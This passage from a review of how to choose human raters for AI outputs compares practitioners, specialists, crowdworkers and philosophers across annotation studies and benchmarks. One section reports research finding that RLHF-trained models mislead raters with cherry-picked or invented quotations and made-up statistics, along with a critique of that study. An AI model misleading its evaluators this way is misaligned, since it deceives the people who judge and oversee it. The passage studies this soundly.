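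The project used these interpretations to train social-work students and to correct their practice labels. Two students then labelled each new tweet. If they disagreed, a resident or an expert in the lab chose the better reading. Some of the knowledge carried over to new cases. One student worked out that a tweet no resident had explained was a warning not to go out without a gun, by combining the clapping-hands emoji with the local meaning of "lacking", which is being caught off guard.

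This resembles the neonatal nurses, whose unspoken cues became a training programme. But Frey and colleagues didn't test trained students against untrained ones, so it is hard to say how much the training helped. The 2019 comparison suggests that such training fails to convey much of what residents know, at least about aggression. The students in that study were also trained on residents' insights, but they still missed about three-quarters of the tweets that a resident flagged.

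The residents' knowledge goes out of date as rivalries between gangs shift, so the project had to keep going back to them. Their readings also sometimes conflicted, because each man knew a different part of gang life. Frey and colleagues treat these conflicts as information about what a tweet could mean, and doubt that every tweet has one correct reading. A reward model's single score can't easily capture that information.

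Patton and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict where residents and students would disagree, using features such as whether an image showed a gun or a hand gesture. After only 50 tweets, it had an F1 score of about 0.55, against a baseline of about 0.25. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are real. The model was far from perfect, but it could help a developer save residents' time by choosing which items to send them.

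### Activists and crowdworkers

People who know more about a subject don't always flag more. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, had feminist and anti-racism activists label tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, then gave 6,909 of the same tweets to crowdworkers. By majority vote, the crowdworkers marked about 26% of the tweets as hate speech, while the activists marked about 15%. In Chicago, by contrast, the people with more local knowledge flagged more. Experience can reveal a threat in what looks like an ordinary hand sign, and it may also help someone see that an offensive tweet isn't hate speech.

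The crowdworkers agreed with one another moderately well, with a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their majority vote agreed less well with the activists' labels, with a kappa of 0.34. On tweets where the crowdworkers were unanimous, agreement with the activists rose to 0.70, though those tweets were probably easier for everyone. The activists could also skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowdworkers never saw those, so the comparison leaves out some of the hardest cases.

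Waseem suggests having crowdworkers label everything and asking experts mainly about the tweets on which the crowdworkers disagree. This would save a lot of expert time, but in Chicago it would have missed most of the 350 conflicts over aggression. In about 330 of them, the two students agreed that there was no aggression, so no resident would have seen those tweets.

Waseem also trained tweet classifiers on each set of labels. With the best combination of features for each group, the classifier reached an F1 score of 91.2 (out of 100) on the activists' labels and 83.9 on the crowdworkers'. Waseem concludes that systems trained on expert labels perform better. However, each classifier was tested on labels from its own group, so the scores measure how predictable each group's labels were, not whether they were right.

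Much of the gap also comes from how rarely the activists labelled tweets as hate speech. Waseem's baseline scores, 77.8 on the activists' labels and 70.8 on the crowdworkers', match those of a program that always answers "neither". Both classifiers beat their baseline by about 13 points. On an older set of tweets that Waseem had labelled with a colleague, Waseem's best system was no better than the earlier system at separating hate speech from other tweets, and much worse at sorting it into racism and sexism.

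The activists had both theoretical and applied knowledge of hate speech, so the study can't show which made the difference. Waseem also treated them as a single rater for privacy reasons, which hides how much they agreed with each other.

### Philosophers and moral judgement

Moral judgements are harder to check, because there may be no fact, like a song lyric, that settles a dispute. Whether the man lends his brother the money or refuses, no later event will prove that the advice he received was right. Researchers can still look for changes in a rater's verdict that almost anyone would call a mistake, such as a change that depends only on which of two dilemmas she read first.

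Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups on several types of dilemma. Changing the order of the dilemmas shifted the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts.

The order also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The share of philosophers who endorsed it was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. This is some evidence against the view that theory-trained raters derive their verdicts from principles, since some of them seem to have chosen the principle to fit a verdict they had just given.

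In a later, larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people. In one version, someone could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. In another, someone could stop it by pushing a hiker in front of it. Of those who read the side-track version first, 24% rated the two actions as morally equal, compared with 45% of those who read the hiker version first. A philosophy degree did not detectably reduce this effect of order.

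To test whether reflection would reduce order effects, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about other versions and wordings of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. The answers of philosophers who said they were experts on these very dilemmas, or that they already had stable opinions about them, shifted no less than those of other philosophers.

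Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a plan that would certainly save some people and a gamble that might save everyone or no one, with the same number of survivors on average. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the question described the outcomes as deaths, compared with 32% when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

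The finding about principles is less secure. In the 2015 study, philosophers' support for double effect was nearly the same in both orders of the dilemmas (59% and 62%).

Philosophers can reasonably reply that resisting order effects is only one part of expertise. Order also influences what people see and hear, but that doesn't make eyesight useless. A philosopher could be as easily swayed by order as anyone else and still give better verdicts on average, or notice considerations that others miss. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite research finding that philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. That skill might matter more for writing a rubric than for choosing quickly between two answers.

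Philosophers may also resist some biases better than others. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. Overall, framing affected both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. In one scenario, a question about diverting a shark mentioned either the five swimmers this would save or the fisherman it would kill. The wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann count this as a real advantage for philosophers, but the evidence is weak. An effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when the groups barely differ, and Horvath and Wiegmann did not correct for testing several scenarios.

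These results remove one reason to prefer philosophers as raters, but they give no reason to prefer practitioners. The comparison group was other academics in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study and laypeople in Horvath and Wiegmann's. Neither study looked separately at people who deal with moral conflicts for a living, such as hospice nurses or family mediators. A developer can easily reduce order effects by showing items to different raters in different orders, so that the shifts mostly cancel out in the average. Wording effects are harder to deal with, because every rater usually reads the same instructions.

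### Practical wisdom and philosophers' rubrics

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to think and behave, ranks ethical practice above ethical theorising. On that view, a model should above all handle real situations well, and a doctorate in moral philosophy is not obviously the right qualification for judging whether it does. This doesn't establish that practitioners should do the rating, since skill at handling family conflicts may not carry over to rating another person's written advice.

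*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning in AI models, instead used 53 experts in moral philosophy. About 64% had doctorates (counting law degrees), and the rest had lower degrees plus relevant professional experience. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, such as identifying the people the decision affects, and weighted each from −3 (a serious fault) to +3 (essential). A second expert reviewed each set of criteria. An LLM judge can check the resulting 23,018 criteria one at a time.

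Once the criteria exist, people can apply them fairly consistently. Two experts who independently checked whether models' answers met them had a kappa of 0.75. It is harder to establish whether the philosophers chose the right criteria. The team tested this partly by asking experts to write good answers of about 500 words to 30 dilemmas, with different experts defending opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics didn't noticeably favour either conclusion, which is reassuring because a rubric should reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion. But both scores were well below the maximum of 1, so even a careful expert answer apparently leaves out a good deal of what another expert considers important, although the word limit must explain some of the omissions.

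The AI models did poorly on some parts of the benchmark, meeting on average fewer than half of the criteria for weighing considerations against each other. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that much of the apparent weakness came from the rubrics and from the way the benchmark posed the task. By their count, 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. If that count is right, experts who work from explicit criteria don't always follow instructions for writing them.

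Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics for the same dilemmas. On a sample of 100, rubrics by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. In a separate comparison of 100 dilemmas, the philosophers' rubrics missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models' rubrics missed of the philosophers' points, even though Zhu and Lazar had picked dilemmas that seemed to favour the philosophers.

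One reason to discount these results somewhat is that language models decided which points matched, and a long list of fairly generic considerations will match many points. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, covered 86% of the philosophers' content, slightly more than the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test that ranks those two models in that order probably measures something other than moral insight. The number of points in a rubric is also weak evidence that they are the ones that matter. Still, the study gives a developer a reason to have a model draft a list of considerations before paying a philosopher to choose among them and weight them.

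Neither study had a separate group of practitioners write rubrics. For the loan, a family mediator might add a criterion that both philosophers and models overlook, such as whether the reply helps the man say no to his brother without ending the relationship. Or she might write much the same list as everyone else.

### The missing comparison

Direct evidence on AI outputs seems to be very scarce. Lin and colleagues had experts from both research and industry score business proposals, but there were too few in either group to compare. Medicine and law are poor fields for a clean comparison because most doctors and lawyers have both theoretical training and practical experience.

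Teaching might be a better field for this comparison. Some education researchers have never run a classroom, and some tutors with decades of experience have never studied how people learn. A developer could ask both groups, along with some generalists and some people with both backgrounds, to choose between pairs of model-written explanations. Everyone would need the same instructions and the same amount of time, which the raters in Chicago didn't have. Pupils could then learn from one explanation or the other, chosen at random, and take a test a few weeks later. Their results would show which group of raters was better at picking the explanations that taught more.

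## Specialists and generalists compared on the same outputs

Studies comparing specialists with generalists are easier to find than studies comparing kinds of specialist, and some use AI outputs. One of the most direct uses MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024. Each of its 10,461 items has a prompt and answers from two of six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged every item, choosing the better answer or calling it a tie.

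In MultiPref, an expert is someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models that uses the dataset. MultiPref therefore compares people with and without a credential. An electrician with thirty years' experience but without such a degree would presumably have counted as a crowdworker, even when rating answers about wiring.

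### Two experts and two crowdworkers

Miranda and colleagues assumed that raters within each group did not vary, and left the matter to later research. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) checked this assumption and found it wrong, because the two experts on an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

The experts had no majority view on half the items, so the result depends on the rule the analyst uses to settle them. Under the rules Jha tried, experts and crowdworkers preferred opposite answers on between 2.5% and 29.8% of items. Jha's main analysis avoids the problem by keeping only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. On those items, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and preferred opposite answers 9.2% of the time.

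*Whose Gold?* is a single-author preprint by Jha, an independent researcher who promises to release the code once a venue accepts the paper. Jha wrote down the decision rules before running each analysis, and reports a failed run and an explanation that turned out to be wrong. That is reassuring, but someone else still needs to confirm the figures.

### Disagreement between groups and within them

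A gap of 23.6% between experts and crowdworkers may not be an effect of expertise. If experts often disagree with each other, an expert and a crowdworker will also often disagree, even when the expert's degree makes no difference to her ratings.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose all four raters come from the same group. On every item, each has a two-in-three chance of preferring one particular answer, a one-in-six chance of preferring the other and a one-in-six chance of calling a tie. Then

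chance that two raters agree = (2/3)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² = 1/2

so any two raters disagree half the time, as MultiPref's experts did. Now split the four raters into two pairs at random, and keep only the items on which both pairs are unanimous. The pairs will still give different labels on about 20% of those items, and name opposite winners on about 10%. Jha's figures for experts and crowdworkers were 23.6% and 9.2%.

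Most of the gap could therefore be ordinary disagreement between people. The calculation is crude, because some real items are much easier than others. That would probably lower the gap that chance produces, so some real difference between the groups may well remain. To measure it, a researcher would compare how often two experts disagree, how often two crowdworkers disagree, and how often an expert disagrees with a crowdworker. If the last rate is no higher than the average of the other two, knowing that a rater is an expert would help little in predicting her answer. Jha reports only the rate for two experts.

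Jha found a similar gap between two groups that both had some claim to expertise. In MT-Bench, an older set of model comparisons, the benchmark's authors and some recruited experts rated the same items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. A gap of this size therefore doesn't show that only one of the groups is expert.

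Two raters per group are also too few to show whether an item divides experts from crowdworkers or divides raters in general. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgements on each pair of answers to open-ended requests and found that raters often split widely. With only four raters, an item that splits everyone evenly can easily look like one on which the two groups disagree.

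The value of expertise also depends on what raters disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found clear disagreement on about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and examined a sample of them for causes, allowing more than one cause for each. Answer length played a part in 38% of cases, formatting in 20% and errors in 14%. A doctorate in chemistry should help a rater spot a mistake about a reaction, but it gives her no special authority on formatting. Some of the other disputes are framework disagreements, where raters apply different coherent standards.

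Even a large, well-measured gap would not show that the experts are right. When the two groups preferred different answers, the experts may have caught a false claim, or the crowdworkers may have noticed that the more accurate answer was hard to follow. Finding out would require an independent standard to check the answers against, and many of the prompts don't have one.

### What happens to rankings of models

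Developers often use ratings to rank models, and in Jha's data, experts' and crowdworkers' labels put the six models in the same order. Each model appears in thousands of comparisons, so many of the disagreements cancel out in its average.

Jha also estimated how likely the models' order was to change. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved their win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them, and that difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The gaps in this ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping but did not. The chance of at least one change in the whole ranking was 28%.

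A longer ranking is less stable because the models are closer together. If ten models cover the same range, neighbours are about 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair has roughly a 20% chance of swapping. Jha therefore puts the chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps at 86%. With twenty models, the chance of some change is 99.97%. These estimates assume that the models are evenly spaced and that the shifts are independent, and six models are too few to check either assumption properly.

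It may not matter much if two models a point or two apart swap places, and a different set of crowdworkers would also cause some swaps. By a rough calculation from Jha's figures, chance alone would move a typical model's win rate by about one point. The observed shifts were nearly twice as large, so the groups probably differ a little on average, although the habits of a few people who rated many outputs could explain some of that. Jha suspects that averaging protects a reward model less from differences between raters, since it learns from individual comparisons, but did not test this.

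### Whose side LLM judges take

Many developers now use language models to rate outputs, and usually defend the practice by reporting how often the models agree with human raters. Jha had three open-weight models each judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, with the two answers shown in both orders. All three models agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts.

| Judge | Agreement with experts (%) | Agreement with crowdworkers (%) | Preferences that reversed when the answers changed places (%) |
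|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9 | 53.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7 | 47.9 | 24.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2 | 46.9 | 23.7 |

The agreement figures cover only items on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. On all items, the lean towards the crowd shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it was no longer clearly different from zero. An earlier run of the second judge, with half as many items, was also inconclusive. The lean is probably real, but it is small compared with the judges' other problems. A judge's preference often depended on which answer came first (last column). One judge's verdict changed on more than half of 500 items when only the format for giving it was changed.

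Nobody knows why the judges lean towards the crowd. Jha first blamed noise in the human labels, but then the most consistent judges should have leaned most towards the crowd, and they leaned least. Jha suggests instead that companies train most models on preferences from paid crowdworkers, so the judges may have inherited the crowd's tastes. Jha couldn't check this without access to the training data.

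LLMs do not resemble crowdworkers on every task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares both groups with human coders on text coding, which means sorting passages into the categories of a written codebook. The LLMs agreed with the human coders about as often as those coders agreed with one another, while 165 American crowdworkers agreed with the coders consistently less. One possible reason for the difference from Jha's result is that a codebook gives the LLM a standard to apply, whereas an LLM judge asked only which answer is better has to rely on a standard from its training.

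A figure such as "our judge agrees with humans 54% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also says which humans. A single figure may also hide lower agreement on answers that divide raters, a pattern Jiang and colleagues found in both LLM judges and reward models.

### How wrong answers convince raters

Specialists should have their clearest advantage in catching factual mistakes. A generalist who can't check a claim has to judge the answer by how it reads, and a wrong answer can read very well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long, and tests whether training on human preferences makes this worse.

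Wen and colleagues compared raters' verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF in two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide. In the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences.

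| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF (%) | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Story questions, general reward | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models hardly became more accurate, but raters approved their outputs more often. In the first row, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

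Errors in the outputs had become harder to find. Before RLHF, a model might argue for one answer and then for the other, which raters noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported them with cherry-picked or invented quotations. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs had also become harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote.

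Later work casts doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories very short during training. In about 86–88% of cases, the model didn't receive enough of the story to work out the answer, so it could hardly learn to be right. The reward models were given none of the story and could only favour arguments that sounded right.

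When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only one of the three set-ups, and they changed several things at once. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but think Wen and colleagues' figures exaggerate the effect.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and their criticism weakens that part less. Whatever made the arguments persuasive, people who had the story in front of them accepted most of the wrong ones. The main cause may have been lack of time. The raters had three minutes, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most adults would need around a quarter of an hour to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

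The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant training and still made more mistakes when judging outputs from models trained with RLHF, so the study isn't evidence about ignorant raters. It did not compare raters of different ability. Its results give a developer more reason to pay for rating time than for credentials, and a hurried specialist could be fooled in the same way. The models were small ones from 2023. More capable models can construct better arguments, which probably makes hurried rating riskier now.

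### Trained writers and ordinary readers

In creative writing, specialists agree with one another much more than generalists do, which makes the gap between the two groups harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare pairs of short passages. A trained writer wrote one passage in each pair and an AI model wrote the other, both imitating the same well-known author, and neither group knew which was which. The 28 writers were both theory-trained and practitioners, since they held or were taking a Master of Fine Arts, the usual graduate degree in creative writing.

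In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the author's complete works. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage.

| Readers and AI condition | Closer to the author's style (%) | Better written (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompted AI | 29 | 27 |
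| General readers, prompted AI | 51 | 57 |
| Trained writers, fine-tuned AI | 74 | 58 |
| General readers, fine-tuned AI | 80 | 70 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues publish the percentages for fine-tuned AI, and the percentages for prompted AI are calculated from their odds ratios. They describe the trained writers' preference for human work as six- to eight-fold, which sounds stronger than 71% or 73% because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. This squares the ratio of how often the writers chose each.

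On quality, trained writers strongly preferred the human passages to those from prompted AI, while general readers slightly preferred the AI passages. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.41 on quality. The general readers' kappa was 0.08, which is barely above chance. One general reader's choice is a very poor predictor of another's, although the average of several hundred shows a small, consistent preference. A developer who wants to know the public's taste in prose therefore needs many readers.

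The trained writers' agreement shows that they share a standard but doesn't prove that the standard is right. They came from similar programmes and had written the human passages themselves, although nobody judged their own. They also seem to have reacted partly to signs of machine writing. The more confidently an AI detector identified a prompted passage as AI-generated, the less the trained writers liked it, while general readers mostly didn't mind. Stylistic features, especially clichés, explained about 16% of that effect. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs. The detector caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the trained writers then preferred the AI passages too.

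General readers aren't necessarily wrong to tolerate clichés, since they can enjoy a phrase that a novelist has seen many times. But a chatbot's users read many passages. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers fell into two groups, centred on time as a river and time as a weaver. A rater who sees one of these answers may reasonably like it, while someone who has read many can notice repetition that users may tire of only after months. This is a good argument for including trained readers even when the product is for everyone, though nobody seems to have tested whether their dislikes predict what users will later tire of.

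Studies of poetry show a similar taste for accessible writing, but without a specialist group. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, tested non-expert readers on poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets. According to a press release from Nature Asia, 696 people rated the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and originality. Those who didn't know who wrote the poems preferred the AI ones. Those told that AI wrote them gave lower ratings on 13 of the qualities, regardless of the real author. Developers should therefore hide a text's origin from raters.

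Porter and Machery think that the AI poems were simpler and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, replied with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The two views are compatible, since a poem can be banal and still please most readers. A developer has to choose between poems that most people like on first reading and poems that stand up to close attention.

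### Professional translators and crowdworkers

Specialists have a firmer basis for their judgements in translation, because they can point to the words that are wrong. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) studied entries to a 2020 machine-translation competition alongside human translations. The systems are out of date, but the comparison of raters is still useful.

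Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same translations from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found. Most major errors counted for 5 points, most minor ones for 1, and a segment too garbled to analyse for 25. The table shows four of the ten Chinese-to-English translations, with ranks in brackets.

| Translation | Crowdworkers' score | Professionals' score | Professionals' error points (lower is better) |
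|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| THUNLP, a machine system | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| Online-B, a machine system | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

The crowdworkers recognised the worst system but ranked a machine translation above both human ones. The competition's own crowdworkers had put Human B last of the nine translations they rated, although they compared each translation with a reference version rather than the Chinese original. From English to German, the crowdworkers who used the 0-to-6 scale did better, placing the three human translations first, second and fifth, but their scores ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

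Expertise explains only part of the difference, because each segment received three ratings from professionals and only one from a crowdworker, which made the crowd's averages noisier. But the two groups of professionals, who had no members in common and used different methods, produced almost the same ranking. Someone who doubts that ranking can also look up the errors the professionals marked, which isn't possible with a bare preference.

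Freitag and colleagues warn that inexperienced raters can provide a useful signal when translations are poor, but that this signal may disappear as translations improve. Improvement removes the obvious mistakes first, and the remaining ones are harder to see. The same is probably true of chatbot answers. If so, generalists' ratings, at least of accuracy, become less informative as models get better.

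### Whether an answer helps a layperson

Most users need more than accuracy. In one MultiPref prompt, the user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and isn't sure what it means. The two answers differ in difficulty, and one explains the term through a particular interpretation of quantum mechanics. Zhang and colleagues list complexity as one cause of disagreement, and found it in about 10% of the cases they examined.

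A physicist can judge whether each explanation is correct, but she is less able to judge whether a newcomer would follow it, because she already knows the material and can fill any gaps without noticing. A generalist can't fill those gaps, so she is more likely to notice the sentence where she got lost. Because she shares the user's lack of training, a generalist can also judge whether a list of questions about repayment would feel like help or like an interrogation to the man whose brother wants his savings.

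However, a rater who feels that she has understood an answer may be mistaken, and fluent, confident answers that hide errors also tend to produce that feeling. It would be safer to have her use the answer, such as by explaining the cat in her own words or solving a related problem, and then have a physicist check the result. MultiPref recorded which answers people preferred, which doesn't show whether anyone understood them. A generalist also stands in for the user only when the user is a layperson. If a cardiologist asks about a drug interaction, the developer learns very little from a crowdworker's confusion.

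### The people whom a system affects

Some ratings depend on values. Raters may agree on every fact about a loan between brothers and still disagree about how much family duty should count. A philosophy doctorate or a counsellor's licence doesn't entitle a rater to decide that for everyone else.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should ideally consider the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect. Since nobody can ask them all, the paper suggests choosing a representative sample, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and others who can't easily state their preferences might need someone to speak for them.

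They expect three benefits: a fairer system, wider acceptance of it, and more accurate answers on some factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. The claim about accuracy has to be tested, and the results on translation show that a crowd can do worse than a few professionals. The claim about fairness doesn't depend on who judges better, just as a tenant has a reason to want a say in the rules of her building even if an architect would write better ones.

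This is an argument for consulting affected people, not for hiring cheap raters, since crowdworkers may be no more representative of a chatbot's users than a group of philosophers is. Some affected people are also practitioners, like the Chicago residents who labelled tweets, so there are two reasons to consult them.

Consulting people doesn't by itself settle what to do. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three replies to the man with the brother:

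| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A majority prefers reply A to reply B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, so every reply loses to one of the others. Three established voting methods each pick a different winner from these rankings, so the choice of method decides the result. A developer that averages everyone's ratings has also chosen a method, perhaps without realising it.

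Affected people could also have a say without rating individual outputs. Conitzer and colleagues discuss systems that learn from a written list of principles, which affected people could help to write. They could decide, for example, that a chatbot should never use guilt to push someone towards a financial decision, and specialists could then judge whether a particular reply does so. But people often discover what they think about a principle only when they see it applied, so a group that approved the rule might still find some of the replies it rules out acceptable.

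## How a rater's expertise is measured

Specialists can help decide whether a reply uses guilt only if the developer knows which of them judge well. James Shanteau and his colleagues point out in *Performance-based assessment of expertise* that right answers are seldom available in the fields where experts work, which is why people need experts. Developers can therefore seldom test specialists by comparing their answers with the right ones. They rely instead on substitute measures, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false.

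### Credentials and interviews

Hiring people for their degrees or experience assumes that those who look qualified judge better. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested this assumption on 123 people working in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. At six workshops, participants introduced themselves and then rated how well they expected everyone, including themselves, to answer factual questions about their field. They largely agreed about who the experts were, even at workshops where most were strangers and had heard only one-minute introductions. People with more years of experience got higher ratings.

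Those ratings predicted accuracy poorly. After group discussion, the correlation between status and accuracy ranged from 0.47 in the expected direction to 0.12 in the opposite one, and none of the six correlations was statistically significant. But the groups were small, and with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. The average, weighted by workshop size, was about 0.18 in the expected direction, so status probably carries a little information about accuracy. Mercor's video interviews with applicants may well measure the same kind of impression.

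Some credentials may be more informative than others. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of natural resource management, checked 76 people's estimates against known answers. Title, age and employer made no clear difference, but there was some evidence that people who had published at least one report or paper were better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

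*The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment*, on grading a Chinese herbal medicine, comes closer to comparing practice with theory. Graders with longer careers did better, while educational background made no detectable difference. It is unclear how strongly this favours practitioners, because the main text describes the improvement as accuracy but a figure caption describes it as reproducibility. The experienced graders may only have been more consistent.

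### Gold items

A developer can also test raters directly with gold items, which have answers fixed in advance. Platforms mix these in with ordinary work and drop raters who match the fixed answers too rarely. This is a good way to catch people who click at random, since nobody would dispute the right choice between a sensible reply and gibberish. Testing skill is harder, because someone has to write the answer key, and the test assumes that the key is right.

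Suppose the philosopher writes the answer key for a test of 100 replies, marking each as manipulative or fine. The counsellor takes the test and needs 80% to pass.

| Items | Number | Counsellor right | Key right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor matches the key | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Counsellor differs from the key | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| All items | 100 | 95 | 80 |

The platform measures only agreement with the key, so it rejects the counsellor for matching 75 items, even though she is 95% accurate and the key is 80% accurate. A rater who made no mistakes would match the key on exactly 80 items and barely pass. A student who had learned to give the same answers as the philosopher, including the mistakes, would score 100 while being right 80% of the time.

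The counsellor's result isn't a freak case. If a rater and a key make mistakes independently on items with two possible answers, then

expected match rate = a × k + (1 − a) × (1 − k)

where a is the rater's accuracy and k is the key's. For the counsellor this gives 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 77%. With a key that was 99% accurate, she would match it about 94% of the time. A demanding pass mark therefore makes sense only when the key is considerably better than the raters. If people trained in the same theory make similar mistakes, the test also favours them over equally accurate outsiders.

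*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in the reasoning that AI models write out, is an example of this circularity. It used its own set of labels and its own screening test, and the eight of 12 candidates who scored above 60% became annotators. They agreed with one another well, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.80 in two groups. This is good evidence that people can apply the labels consistently, but because the annotators were selected for applying the labels as intended, their agreement doesn't show that the labels divide up harmful reasoning sensibly.

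Practitioners can also write circular answer keys. In *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, the decisions of 33 health and social care professionals determined which scenarios counted as abuse. The researchers acknowledge that neither experience nor education guarantees expertise. If the counsellor had written the answer key for the 100 replies, a philosopher with a different but defensible view might have failed.

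On contested subjects, a gold test can also select for opinions. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 crowdworkers label tweets for misogynistic hate speech. Two of the researchers drafted the answer key, and a third, an expert in anti-discrimination law, settled the final answers. Raters' political leanings, personality and sexist attitudes all affected how often they matched the key. If the key is right, a developer should welcome this effect, because people with sexist attitudes may be worse at spotting misogyny. But if some of the labels are a matter of opinion, the test partly selects for agreement with three researchers. Hettiachchi and colleagues say that their key is not equivalent to the truth.

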